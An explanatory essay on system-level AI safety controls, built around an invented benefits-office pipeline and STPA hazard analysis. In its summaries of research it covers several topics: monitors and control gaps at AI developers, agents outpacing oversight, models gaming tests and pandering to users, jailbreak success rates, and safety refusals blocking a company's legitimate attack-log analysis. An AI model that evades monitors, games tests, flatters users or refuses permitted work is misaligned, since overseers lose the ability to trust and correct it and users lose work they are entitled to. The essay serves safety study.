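# System-level controls for trustworthy AI

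## Models, systems and the controls around them

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs. Most models today learn their behaviour from large numbers of examples, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. People rarely use a model on its own. A bank or a hospital connects it to sources of data, gives it instructions, surrounds it with ordinary software and puts staff in charge of its outputs. System-level controls apply to this whole system and include checks on incoming data, records of what happened, limits on access and human review. Researchers disagree about how much safety should depend on these controls, and about whether they catch failures that tests of the model miss.

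The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI system as one or more models integrated with other components, such as a chat interface, for practical use. The language model behind a chatbot, for example, is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every word fragment that might come next. Other software has to supply the text, choose a fragment using the probabilities and feed it back in. With a calculator added, the same model gets more sums right, so even its performance at arithmetic depends partly on the rest of the system.

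"System" has a broader meaning here than in that definition. It includes the model's data, instructions, software, tools and permissions, as well as its users and the people who oversee it, because a clerk who approves a payment can cause or stop a failure just as code can. The pipeline is the sequence of steps that brings data to the model and its outputs to where they are used.

An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can take a series of actions with little human direction, such as searching files, sending emails or buying things. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, identifies this ability to act as the important difference between agents and earlier generative models. A chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if somebody relies on it, but an agent may already have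 carried out a wrong action by the time anyone reads about it.

Most systems involve a developer, which builds the model, and a deployer, which puts it to use in a particular setting. Laws define these roles differently and attach duties to them. In practice, the roles can overlap. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that Microsoft and Google both make models and provide services that run on them, and that a customer who trains a bought model further for its own purposes starts to resemble a developer. They also find no standard way to list everything a system depends on or to say who is responsible for the connections between its parts, and they warn of blind spots at those connections.

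### What checks on the model can show

A model-level check is a test of the model, or training meant to make it safe, that leaves out the surrounding system. No test can isolate a language model completely, because it needs some prompt and some rule for choosing the model's output. Every test therefore runs a small system, which usually differs from the one the deployer will run.

Capability tests give a model a fixed list of tasks and score the results. A high score is good evidence that the model can do those tasks under those conditions, but weaker evidence about anything else. Results before deployment do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in real use, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". This is partly because test tasks are tidier than real ones. Test questions also leak into training data, which inflates scores. Models now more often distinguish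 tests from real use and find loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release.

Red teaming is a deliberate search for failures, in which people or programs try to make the model misbehave. What it can show is lopsided. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, while an unsuccessful search proves only that this team, with this much time, did not find one. The number of attempts matters a good deal. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, collected developers' own figures for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, and found that attackers who could try ten times got past a model's safeguards about half the time, though the rate was falling. If the ten attempts were independent (they probably are not, since attackers learn), that would mean a success rate of only about 7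 per cent per attempt:

$$1-(1-p)^{10}=0.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.067$$

A tester who tried only once would usually have seen nothing wrong. Ziosi and colleagues add that red teaming depends heavily on the testers' skill and regularly misses failures before deployment.

Alignment training is meant to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and further training shifts the model towards the kind of answer they rated highly. In adversarial training, developers write attacks that draw harmful behaviour out of the model and then train it to refuse them. Both methods change the model without measuring it, so evidence that they worked has to come from capability tests and red teaming, with the limits just described. The ratings are also an imperfect guide, because raters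 make mistakes, disagree with one another and tend to like answers that agree with them. Ziosi and colleagues cite leading language models' habit of pandering to a user's preferences at the expense of truth. The training instils a tendency to produce what raters approved of, which overlaps, often by a lot, with what a deployer needs, but it probably did not cover the deployer's own forms, records and rules.

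All of this concerns what the model does with its input, not whether the input was right or what happened to the output afterwards.

### The benefits office

The example throughout is an invented benefits office that helps people pay their rent. Staff scan paper claim forms, software extracts the figures and joins them to stored records, and a model proposes a payment. A caseworker approves the proposal, a payment tool carries it out, and the system logs each step. A technology company developed the model, and the office deploys it.

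Even if the company's tests were thorough and the model now behaves exactly as it did in them, things can still go wrong at every stage.

| Stage | What happens | What can go wrong while the model works as tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scanning | A clerk feeds the paper form through a scanner. | Two sheets stick together, and the page with the claimant's savings never enters the system. |
| 2. Extraction | Software reads the figures off the image. | The software drops a zero and turns weekly earnings of £300 into £30. |
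| 3. Joining | A program attaches the figures to the claimant's stored record. | Two claimants share a name and a date of birth, and the program picks the wrong one. |
| 4. Proposal | The model works out a payment from the joined record and the office's instructions. | The instructions still contain last year's rates, and the model applies them faultlessly. |
| 5. Approval | A caseworker accepts, changes or rejects the proposal. | The caseworker has sixty claims left at four o'clock and approves this one without opening the scan. |
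| 6. Payment | The payment tool sends the money. | The bank's confirmation arrives late, the tool tries again, and the claimant receives the money twice. |
| 7. Logging | The system records each step as it happens. | The log keeps the proposal but not the version of the record behind it, so nobody can work out later why the amount was wrong. |

The dropped zero deserves a closer look, because the arithmetic shows how such an error slips past a test of the model. Say the office pays £200 a week, less half of whatever the claimant earns above £100. Someone who earns £300 should get

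$$200 - 0.5 \times (300-100) = 100$$

pounds a week. With £30 in the record, the earnings fall below the £100 line and the model proposes the full £200. That is the right answer for the record it received, and twice what the claimant is due. A tester who put the same record to the model would mark the answer correct. Nor does the output look odd, since £200 is an amount the office pays every day.

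The software that reads the scans may well contain a trained model too, with its own tests. In this example, "the model" always means the one that proposes payments, and the reading software counts as part of the system around it.

As described, the model makes one proposal and a person decides, so the office is not using an agent. It would be using one if it let the model look up records, write to claimants for missing documents and call the payment tool by itself. A wrong figure could then go from the form to the claimant's bank account without anyone having looked at it.

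### Controls that prevent, detect and correct

A system-level control is a measure outside the model that prevents, detects or corrects a failure anywhere in the pipeline. Preventive controls stop a failure before it takes effect. Detective controls reveal that one has happened or is under way, and corrective controls limit the damage or undo it.

A data check is usually preventive. Suppose the claim form asks both for weekly earnings and for the total over the last four weeks. Software can multiply the weekly figure by four and hold the claim if the result doesn't match the total. A claim with £30 in the first box and £1,200 in the second would go to a clerk instead of the model. But if the extraction software drops a zero from both figures, they are still consistent and the claim goes through.

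Access limits are also preventive, because they make some actions impossible whatever the model proposes. The office might set up its payment tool to pay only into the bank account already on the claimant's record. This applies least privilege, the rule that each person or program gets only the access its current task needs. This limit would not prevent the dropped zero, where the right person receives the wrong amount.

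The office's audit log, a time-ordered record of inputs, actions, approvals and changes, helps detect problems, but only if a person or program reads it. For example, if a program matches each night's payments against the day's approvals, two payments against one approval will show up by morning.

In human review, a person examines an output or action and has the power to change it. The timing of the review determines what kind of control it is. The caseworker's approval is preventive because it comes before the money is paid. If a claimant complains of underpayment and a second caseworker opens the original scan, recalculates the amount and pays the difference, the review is corrective.

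A detective control is of little use unless it leads to a response. Ziosi and colleagues make this point about monitors (software, often another model, that reads activity and flags or blocks what looks harmful). In their account, monitoring mainly supports detection and escalation, and its value depends on whether a flag leads soon enough to human review, restricted access or a return to an earlier version of the system. A monitor that blocks actions outright is a preventive control, but it sometimes blocks legitimate ones.

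A monitor's position also determines what it can detect. Bengio and colleagues list several places to monitor: the computing hardware, the inputs, the model's internal computations, the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before answering, and the outputs. Most of these are in or next to the model. In the benefits office, a monitor on the output would find nothing wrong with a proposal of £200, and it would miss the duplicate payment, which happens later. For agents, Bengio and colleagues also describe controls further from the model, such as requiring a user to confirm an agent's plan before it acts, and letting users set explicit permissions while the system keeps an auditable log. In late 2025, they judged the schemes for permissions and logs too new for anyone to say how well they would work at scale.

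Casper and Mindermann set out ten principles for managing agents, and several of them fit the same scheme. Least privilege helps prevent failures. Traceable identity (knowing which agent acted, and for whom) and auditability help people detect and reconstruct them. Interruptibility, the ability to stop an agent partway, limits the damage. They say the evidence for the ten principles is uneven, and thinnest for systems in which several agents interact.

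Other authors draw some of the boundaries differently. Ziosi and colleagues use "data-level mitigation" mostly to mean filtering training data, so that a model never learns, for example, how to help with a chemical attack. Here, that filtering is part of making the model safe, while a data check examines the data that arrive once the system is in use. Ziosi and colleagues also count as system-level some techniques that alter a model's internal computations while it runs, without retraining it. These are borderline cases, and how they are classified makes little difference in the benefits office.

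### Three views of where to secure safety

Some hold that safety is a property of the whole system, so engineers should look for hazards in the way its parts interact. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under unfavourable conditions. Others hold that developers should make the model itself safe first and treat the controls around it as a supplement. A third view is that organisations are the weak point, because tests and controls work only as well as the people who fund them, staff them and act on the results.

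## The case that safety belongs to the whole system

The view that safety belongs to the whole system grew up among engineers who worked on aircraft, missiles and chemical plants. Traditionally, engineers judged such systems piece by piece. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe the usual procedure: split the system into components, work out how often each one fails, and combine the results into a figure for the whole. If each of the seven stages in the benefits office worked 99 times out of 100, and the stages failed independently, a claim would pass through all of them without a failure about 93 per cent of the time:

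$$0.99^7 \approx 0.93$$

Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks this kind of calculation suited the electromechanical systems of earlier decades. It works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same way in the system as they do alone, and don't affect one another through feedback. Software lets engineers connect so many parts in so many ways that these conditions often no longer hold.

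The duplicate payment in the benefits office can happen even when the bank and the payment tool both work as specified. If the bank promises to confirm each payment within an hour, but the tool tries again after ten minutes without confirmation, the claimant receives the money twice when confirmation takes longer than that. The 93 per cent figure does not include this error, because no stage has failed.

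### Accidents without a failed component

Leveson's examples include the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that used engines to slow its descent. Its software had to shut off the engines at landing, which it detected through sensors in the legs. Unfolding the legs also set off these sensors. This was predictable, but the software requirements did not mention it, perhaps because nobody planned for the software to be running when the legs unfolded. The programmers had started it early to spread the load on the processor. The false signals triggered the shutdown 40 metres above the surface.

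A more everyday case comes from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The devices worked as designed, but they disabled every one of the company's cars on a moving ferry, and the ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived.

In these examples, a component counts as having failed when it does not do what its specification requires. Somebody made a mistake by leaving the false signals out of the lander's requirements, but a tester who checked the software against those requirements would have passed it. A tester would similarly pass the model that proposes £200 for a record showing earnings of £30.

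Leveson therefore treats safety as a matter of control. In her model of accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident happens when nothing keeps the behaviour of the system within safe limits. Broken parts are one reason for that among several. The basic unit is a control loop, which has four elements:

- The controller is a person, program or organisation that makes decisions.
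- A control action is what the controller does, such as giving a command or an approval.
- The controlled process is whatever the action is supposed to influence.
- Feedback is the information that comes back to the controller about the state of the process.

The controller uses feedback to form a picture of what is going on and choose the next action. (Leveson and Thomas call this picture a "process model", which is unrelated to AI models.) Many accidents start when the picture is wrong. The lander's software was the controller, and its feedback wrongly indicated that the craft was already on the ground.

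Missing feedback can also make people look careless when they aren't. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the rudder pedals of a flight simulator, but the same pedals held up in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator did not reproduce this, so the pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. Leveson and Thomas recommend fixing the simulator's software so that pilots feel the dip, although stronger pedals or more training might also have helped.

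### What a model cannot know about its use

An engineer who assesses a lander knows what it is for, but the developer of a language model mostly does not, because customers will put it to thousands of uses. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls the engineer's work "downstream" safety because the engineer assesses a system in the setting where it will operate, such as the roads, speed limits and weather that a self-driving car will meet. "Upstream" safety means looking for dangers in the model whatever its eventual use, such as whether it will explain how to make a bomb.

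Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that work on the model alone can make only limited progress on safety. In *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they say that, with a few exceptions, a question about safety makes no sense until someone specifies the context.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to persuade them to open a harmful attachment or web page. In their own small tests, they found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. The email may contain only a reminder of a close deadline and a request to click on a link. The harm is in the linked page, which the model has no access to. A developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails, including legitimate marketing.

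A model's output probabilities depend only on its input. If a marketer and a criminal type the same request, $x$, the model produces its answer from the same probabilities, $P(y \mid x)$, for both. Further training can change those probabilities, but only for both people at once. Only information outside $x$, such as the page behind a link or the sender's history, can distinguish the two cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the same problem arises with biological weapons, where most of the questions a terrorist would ask are ordinary questions about biology. It also arises with disinformation, because true stories presented misleadingly can do more damage than false ones. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy that found the damage was fifty times as great. A model that refused every request to write something false would still summarise accurate news stories for someone who planned to use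 them to mislead people.

They recommend that most defences against misuse sit outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of harmful web addresses. They also recommend that people who assess a model measure its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible.

The other two recommendations concern red teaming. Narayanan and Kapoor would use it as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, rather than to find out whether people can misuse a model, since the answer is always yes. They would also have outsiders lead it, because developers have an incentive not to look for the strongest attacks. A developer that built the most powerful attack it could, and found that it worked, would have to admit to releasing a product that it could not make safe.

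Narayanan and Kapoor concede some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so it is important to train models to refuse requests for them. Reproducing memorised copyrighted text is another exception. They first listed sexual images made without the subject's consent too, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the person consented. Many developers have their models refuse all nude images anyway, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this is worthwhile. It seems, then, that a model-level rule can work without context when refusing everyone does little harm, and refusing all nude images does far less harm than refusing to write any emails.

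The essay is mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument also applies, though less strongly, to many accidents, to bias and to prompt injection (text placed in material a model reads, which the model wrongly treats as an instruction). They accept that studying the model makes sense when the worry is bad legal or medical advice, and they do not call red teaming or alignment training useless. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that the best place for a safety measure varies from case to case.

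The argument is most convincing when the model sees only a short request. An agent that reads a company's mail and opens the linked page sees much more of the context, so training can help more. But the missing information may be somewhere no agent can access. In the benefits office, a claimant who earns £30 a week and a claimant whose £300 was recorded as £30 can have identical records. Neither case involves misuse, yet no amount of training would let the model tell them apart from the record alone.

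### A hazard analysis of the benefits office

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is Leveson and Thomas's method for finding such problems in advance. The analyst starts from the outcomes to avoid and works back to their causes. The example below applies STPA to one hazard at the benefits office.

The analyst first lists the losses. A loss is damage to something that matters to anyone with a stake in the system, and its description should name no component and no cause. Three will do for the office:

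- L-1: A claimant loses their home.
- L-2: A claimant ends up in debt to the office.
- L-3: Public money goes to people who are not entitled to it.

Next come the hazards that could lead to these losses. Leveson and Thomas advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the analyst has to say what unsafe means. They also suggest no more than seven to ten hazards for a whole system. The one to follow here is:

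- H-1: The office issues a payment based on income data that do not match the claimant's income. [L-1, L-2, L-3]

The labels in brackets show which losses the hazard can cause. An underpaid claimant with savings may manage until somebody corrects the mistake, while one without savings may be evicted. Writing "the extraction software drops a zero" at this point would be a mistake, because that is a cause, and an analyst who started with it could easily overlook others, such as a record that belongs to a different claimant.

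To get the constraints, the analyst turns the hazard round and adds what must happen if it occurs anyway:

- SC-1: The office must issue payments only on income data that match the claimant's income. [H-1]
- SC-2: If the office issues a payment on wrong income data, it must find out and correct the payment before the claimant loses their home or builds up a debt. [H-1]

Neither constraint specifies how to enforce it. Comparing weekly earnings with the four-week total is one way to enforce SC-1, but choosing it now might rule out a better method.

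The analyst then draws the control structure, which shows who controls what and what feedback they get. As a table, it looks like this:

| Controller | Control action | Controlled process | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Set caseloads and the rules for checking claims | The caseworkers' work | Claims completed each day; complaints |
| Caseworker | Approves, changes or rejects a proposal | The payment tool | The proposal and the joined record; the scan, if the caseworker opens it |
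| Payment tool | Sends the money | The transfer to the claimant | The bank's confirmation |

The model is not in the first column because it only gives the caseworker a proposal. It would become a controller if the office let it call the payment tool itself.

The table shows a weakness. The claimant is the one who knows their real income, but no controller gets feedback from them about the income figure. Managers hear complaints, but mostly from people who received too little. If the payment letter states only an amount, a claimant who receives £200 instead of £100 may well assume that the office calculated it correctly.

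After that, the analyst takes each control action and looks for the circumstances in which it would lead to the hazard. The action itself may be harmless. Clicking "approve" is right for one claim and wrong for the next, so the description has to include the context. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, break an unsafe control action down into five parts: the controller, the type of error, the action, the context and the link to a hazard. There are four types of error, and the caseworker can make all of them:

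| Type of error | Unsafe control action by the caseworker |
|---|---|
| Not taking the action | Does not reject a proposal when the record belongs to another claimant [H-1] |
| Taking the action | Approves a proposal when the income in the record differs from the income on the form [H-1] |
| Taking it too early, too late or in the wrong order | Approves a proposal before a claimant's reported pay rise has reached the record [H-1] |
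| Stopping it too soon or continuing too long | Leaves a weekly payment running after the claimant's earnings have changed [H-1] |

The loss scenarios come last and explain how the hazard could occur. In the second row of the table, where a zero was dropped, the caseworker may have seen only the record, which said £30, and had no reason to doubt it. Or the caseworker may have had the scan open, with £300 on it, but followed an office rule that the record takes priority when the two differ. A better scanner would prevent only the first scenario, because the caseworker in the second already had the correct feedback.

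The hazard can also arise after the caseworker has done everything right. The caseworker may reject the claim after the payment tool has already collected that day's batch, so the rejection never takes effect. Or the rejection takes effect and the caseworker corrects the income, but an overnight update copies the old figure back from the stored record, and next week's payment is wrong again.

Each scenario leads to a requirement. The approval screen should show the income box from the scan next to the figure in the record. The tool should check for rejections just before it pays, and corrections should survive the overnight update. The letter should state the income the office used. None of these requires changing the model. The last two would be easy to miss in a list of ways each stage can break, because the update program works as intended and the letter contains no error.

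The office is invented, so it illustrates the method but isn't evidence that the method finds real faults. Leveson, Thomas and colleagues used the method on real data in *System Safety within Laboratory Data Exchanges* (2023), a report for the US medicines regulator. They interviewed fifty people from laboratories, hospitals, government and industry about how medical tests are ordered and how the results are processed and shared. Starting from two hazards, they found hundreds of unsafe actions and possible causes. They concluded that the persistent problems lay in the interactions between components, where responsibility for exchanging data was unclear and organisations interpreted standards differently. The study wasn't about AI, but a model that reads laboratory results would get its data through those same exchanges.

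Rismani, Dobbe and Moon tried STPA on AI. They analysed a statistical model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a program that learns how much insulin to give a patient, and software that generates images from text. The main steps carried over, but the analysts had to adapt them where a model was hard to interpret, acted with little supervision or could produce widely varying outputs. The losses were also harder to agree on, because people disagree about which generated images are harmful, while everyone wants to avoid a plane crash.

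### Three analyses of an AI developer

The companies that build the most advanced models also use them internally, as agents that write and run code. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines how such a company could lose control of the changes these agents make. It defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the changes in time to prevent serious harm.

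Carlucci and colleagues examined what could still go wrong at an AI company with reasonable internal controls. No developer publishes a complete description of its controls, so they wrote one for a generic company, using published safety frameworks, risk reports and legislation. This company logs and monitors its agents, restricts what at least some of them can do, and normally has a person review their code before it enters the shared codebase.

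They began with Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method for finding missing or inconsistent parts in a description of a system. They set out 21 rows of control relationships, each with a controller, an action, a process and feedback, and found about 50 gaps. The public documents covered monitors, access limits and code review in much more detail than who decides what those controls should enforce.

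For four control actions, no document named anyone to carry them out:

- keeping the policy on what the model may access up to date;
- assessing catastrophic risks from internal use and writing quarterly summaries of them;
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model when confidence in it drops;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, requires risk assessments, summaries and incident reports, so one would expect outsiders to be able to find out who is responsible for them.

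Other gaps concerned speed. Where the sources give a figure, a person reviews suspicious activity about 30 minutes after the interaction ends. Some agents work for hours or a whole day, and one that acted every ten seconds for two hours would take 720 actions before those 30 minutes began. Automatic blocks can stop some actions as they happen, at least for the most autonomous uses, but a human reviewer would see the others only after they were done.

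Carlucci and colleagues also found an imbalance of authority. A senior safety officer may approve the temporary use of a model before its full audit is complete, but they found nobody with a matching power to scale that use back. This may slightly overstate the gap, since their own table of controls includes restricting the scope of deployment among the same officer's decisions. However, the table has no named person who can pause or restrict a model already in use. They add that a company may well have such a person but not mention them in its published documents.

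The second analysis used STPA, with three controllers: a safety team, a software engineer and the coding agent. One of its eight hazards was that the safeguards do not match what the model can actually do. One unsafe control action was that the safety team shuts an agent down too late, after it has produced something harmful. That can happen even when the off switch works, either because the warning sits in a queue or because the team sees the danger at once but has to follow an approval procedure first. Another hazard was that agents act faster than anyone can oversee them, which led to a requirement to slow the agents down or hold back their output until oversight catches up.

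The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), looks for problems that build up from ordinary variation in people's work, even when every control operates as designed. In one of the four patterns Carlucci and colleagues described, many small, sensible adjustments gradually loosen all the controls together. In another, the company upgrades the model overnight while the monitors remain tuned to the old one. In a third, agents write more and more of the codebase, including its tests, so any systematic bias they have also gets into the tests meant to catch it.

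The last pattern affects code review. An agent submits its code with an explanation of what the code does. Even a careful reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently. The monitor's verdict might help, but it comes after the session, when the reviewer may already have accepted the code.

Carlucci and colleagues point out that testing the model would not have produced any of these findings. That is true almost by definition, since model tests don't examine who is allowed to switch the model off. Their study cannot show how often such gaps lead to harm. FRAM in particular relies on watching people at work, but they had only documents about how the work is supposed to be done. The method also assumes that everyone is trying to do a good job, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades its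 controls.

### Judgement without probabilities

Critics can object that these methods depend too much on the analyst, who decides where the system ends, who counts as a controller and which scenarios to record. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts with the same documents would plausibly arrive at different control structures and hazards, and they offer their results as one defensible version. They also used language models to suggest scenarios and patterns, which they then checked, and they warn that this may have skewed what they considered. They defend the methods on the grounds that each judgement is recorded, so others can dispute it.

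The lack of probabilities is a more practical problem. Someone who receives a list of 50 gaps wants to know which to close first, and Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank them. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking findings by the losses they could lead to, which shows how bad an outcome would be but not how likely it is.

Older methods do give numbers, though these can be less reliable than they look. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) describe one such method, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*. Analysts score each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detection, then multiply the three scores. If one analyst gives the dropped zero 6, 4 and 7, the result is 168. A colleague who goes one point lower on each scale gets 90, because multiplying the scores magnifies small differences in judgement.

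Estimating a probability also requires events to count. Leveson argues that software and people do not fail at random the way worn parts do, so failure rates do not suit them. Even for hardware, an estimate can be badly wrong. She cites an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. For loss of control over AI, Carlucci and colleagues say there is no agreed way to break the path to disaster into steps and no catastrophic case to count. They think estimates made from public documents would only look precise.

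A deployer with its own records should still count how often a scenario occurs. The benefits office could pull 500 approved claims, compare each scan with the income in the record, and learn roughly how often the two differ. Once an analyst has written a scenario down, the organisation can often measure it. Carlucci and colleagues leave the ranking of scenarios to people inside a company who have that kind of data.

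In a 2022 study that MIT lists, Faisal Jamal and colleagues ran a better test of the method by checking whether it finds real faults. One expert team used STPA and another used a standard method from the chemical industry to examine a real system whose flaws had already caused a costly incident. Neither team knew about the flaws. The STPA team made critical recommendations that the other team missed and that would have prevented the incident.

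One system is limited evidence, and Thomas, who co-wrote the handbook, also co-wrote that study. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), which he also co-wrote, reports an evaluation by aviation authorities. Experts from American, European and Brazilian agencies took part and identified limitations as well as benefits. The handbook's claim that STPA found everything the older methods found and more in every comparison comes from people who promote STPA. These comparisons are also between STPA and other kinds of hazard analysis. They support the idea that engineers miss faults when they examine parts separately, but they don't measure how many failures of an AI system would get past good tests of its model.

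## The case for making the model itself safe first

Most people who want safer models accept controls around them, but unlike supporters of the system view, they think developers should work on the model first. They argue that some failures are best fixed in the model and that the controls around it may weaken as models become more capable.

In May 2024, O'Keefe used *Jural Networks*, his newsletter on AI and the law, to reply to the AI Snake Oil essay. He thought it made important points and some incorrect ones. He argued that some safety measures belong at the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it. Working out which takes skill, and in his view blanket statements that exclude either place don't help.

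The benefits office has failures of both kinds. Suppose a claimant writes a letter explaining that their hours vary, and the model's summary gives a weekly wage that isn't in the letter. The model's input contained everything it needed, so better training could plausibly fix the fault. To catch it outside the model, somebody would have to compare every summary with its letter. Training can't help with the dropped zero, because the true figure never reached the model.

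Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all this, since they already allow exceptions. O'Keefe's reply leaves open how many there are.

His later work with Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter would require much more of the model. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which restates their proposal, describes agents that refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people they work for. It compares these agents to human employees. The law on people who act for others assumes that they have their own duty to obey the law, so an employer can't profit by passing harmful work to staff. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) discusses systems that accept the law as a standard for their conduct rather than merely avoiding penalties. An agent that only avoids penalties has no reason to behave well when nobody is watching.

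However, the same paper points out that laws written for people may not cover actions that are harmless when a person does them but damaging at the speed and scale of AI. An agent also needs the right facts to obey the law. The model in the benefits office would propose unlawful payments if its instructions contained last year's rates, even if it was built to obey the law.

### Training goes wherever the model goes

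A developer trains a model once, and every copy has the same training. Controls outside the model exist only where somebody builds and maintains them. A small charity might use the same model as the benefits office but have no data checks and nobody to read the logs.

Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose 40 per cent of deployers build a filter that catches 90 per cent of some kind of harmful output. If all deployers use the model equally, the filters catch

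$$0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36$$

or 36 per cent of the total. Training that prevents only half of these outputs, but does so everywhere, beats that. If the filters catch the same share of what is left, the two together stop

$$1 - 0.5 \times (1-0.36) = 0.68$$

The last figure is optimistic if the cases that get past the training also tend to get past the filter. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) raises this problem for alignment techniques. Every technique fails under some conditions, so the value of combining several depends on whether they fail under the same ones.

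A model's flaws also reach everyone who uses it. If it tends to ignore the last page of a long letter, it does so in every office, whereas a badly built filter harms only the organisation that uses it. Developers also have to settle on one pattern of behaviour for people in very different situations. *When guardrails go wrong*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how this affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after OpenAI's agents broke into it in July 2026. Hugging Face wanted a model to help analyse the attack logs. It ran into refusals on safety grounds and ended up using an open model, GLM 5.2, which it could also run on its own computers without sending sensitive data to anyone else.

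The article accepts that models should refuse clearly criminal requests, but it argues for putting more effort into responsible use. A provider can switch off an external filter for a customer it trusts, which is harder to do with a refusal learned in training.

### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's filters, account checks or logs. The only safeguards sure to come with the download are those trained into the weights.

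But the same person can also retrain the model. The earlier edition of Casper and Mindermann's research agenda, *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), reports that a few dozen steps of further training on harmful data can often undo even the best protections against tampering. AE Studio's *CBRN risk mitigation with Anthropic*, a newsletter about the company's joint research on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, explains that such safeguards are fragile because developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add software to catch them, but leave the dangerous knowledge in the model. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, keep working for the same reason.

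One response is to keep the knowledge out from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that filtering pretraining data produces safeguards that resist tampering. This is the more promising version of the open-weights argument, since teaching a model a subject should take more work than removing its reluctance to discuss one. One drawback, as AE Studio points out, is that nobody can teach a model biology without touching on virology. An agent with a search tool might also look up what its developer left out.

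The people likely to remove a downloaded model's safety training are mainly those who intend harm. A careless deployer who forgets to add a filter is unlikely to retrain the model to remove its refusals, so the built-in training still helps. A developer can't rely on either the training or its own filters against a skilled attacker who has the weights, but defences elsewhere, such as the email scanners that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, still work.

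### Ashby's law of requisite variety

A more theoretical argument comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines, living things and organisations. In 1956 W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of different states something can be in. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) gives the simple example of a system with ten states, whose controller needs enough variety to respond appropriately to each of them.

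Suppose a claimant at the benefits office earns £300. The extraction software may record this figure correctly, drop one zero, drop two or add one. A clerk can then keep the recorded figure, multiply it by ten or divide it by ten. The table shows the result of each choice.

| Figure in the record | Leave it | Multiply by 10 | Divide by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £300 (correct) | £300 | £3,000 | £30 |
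| £30 (one zero lost) | £30 | £300 | £3 |
| £3,000 (one zero added) | £3,000 | £30,000 | £300 |
| £3 (two zeros lost) | £3 | £30 | £0.30 |

Even a clerk who always knows what went wrong cannot get £300 from the last row. There are four situations and only three responses, so the clerk must use some response at least twice. Within any column all the results differ, so using a response twice gives two different results. More generally, if $D$ is the number of situations, $R$ the number of responses and $O$ the number of different outcomes,

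$$O \ge \frac{D}{R}$$

Here $O$ is at least 4/3, so there are at least two outcomes, but the office wants only one. A fourth response, multiplying by 100, would solve the problem.

The 2025 *Singapore Consensus* states the law in terms of complexity, saying that safety guarantees are generally possible only if a control system is at least as complex as what it controls. It also uses the law to suggest that human oversight is limited by how quickly people think and how much detail they can attend to. This supports a strong argument for working on the model. As a model gains skills, it can do more things that need a response, while the filter and the reviewer stay the same. Only the model's own abilities are certain to grow along with its skills, so the best hope is a model that uses them for the right ends.

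*On Controllability of AI* (2020) cites Ashby's conclusion that a controller that responds only to errors can never be fully effective. A thermostat, for example, can't turn on the heating until the room has cooled a little. Reviews after the event have the same limitation, which matters most when nobody can undo the harm.

The law doesn't fully support this argument, though. If the clerk can also hold a claim, doing so results in no payment in every row, so one response deals with all four situations. The inequality no longer applies, because it assumed that the same response gives different results in different situations. Access limits work the same way. If the office's payment tool can pay only the account on record, that rule blocks any number of schemes to send the money elsewhere, however clever the model is.

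A clerk who holds every claim makes no wrong payments but isn't useful, because no one gets paid. To pay people correctly and on time, the office has to tell the rows apart, and then the law applies again. Outside controls may therefore stay strong against a capable model by allowing it to do less. How much less has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the law.

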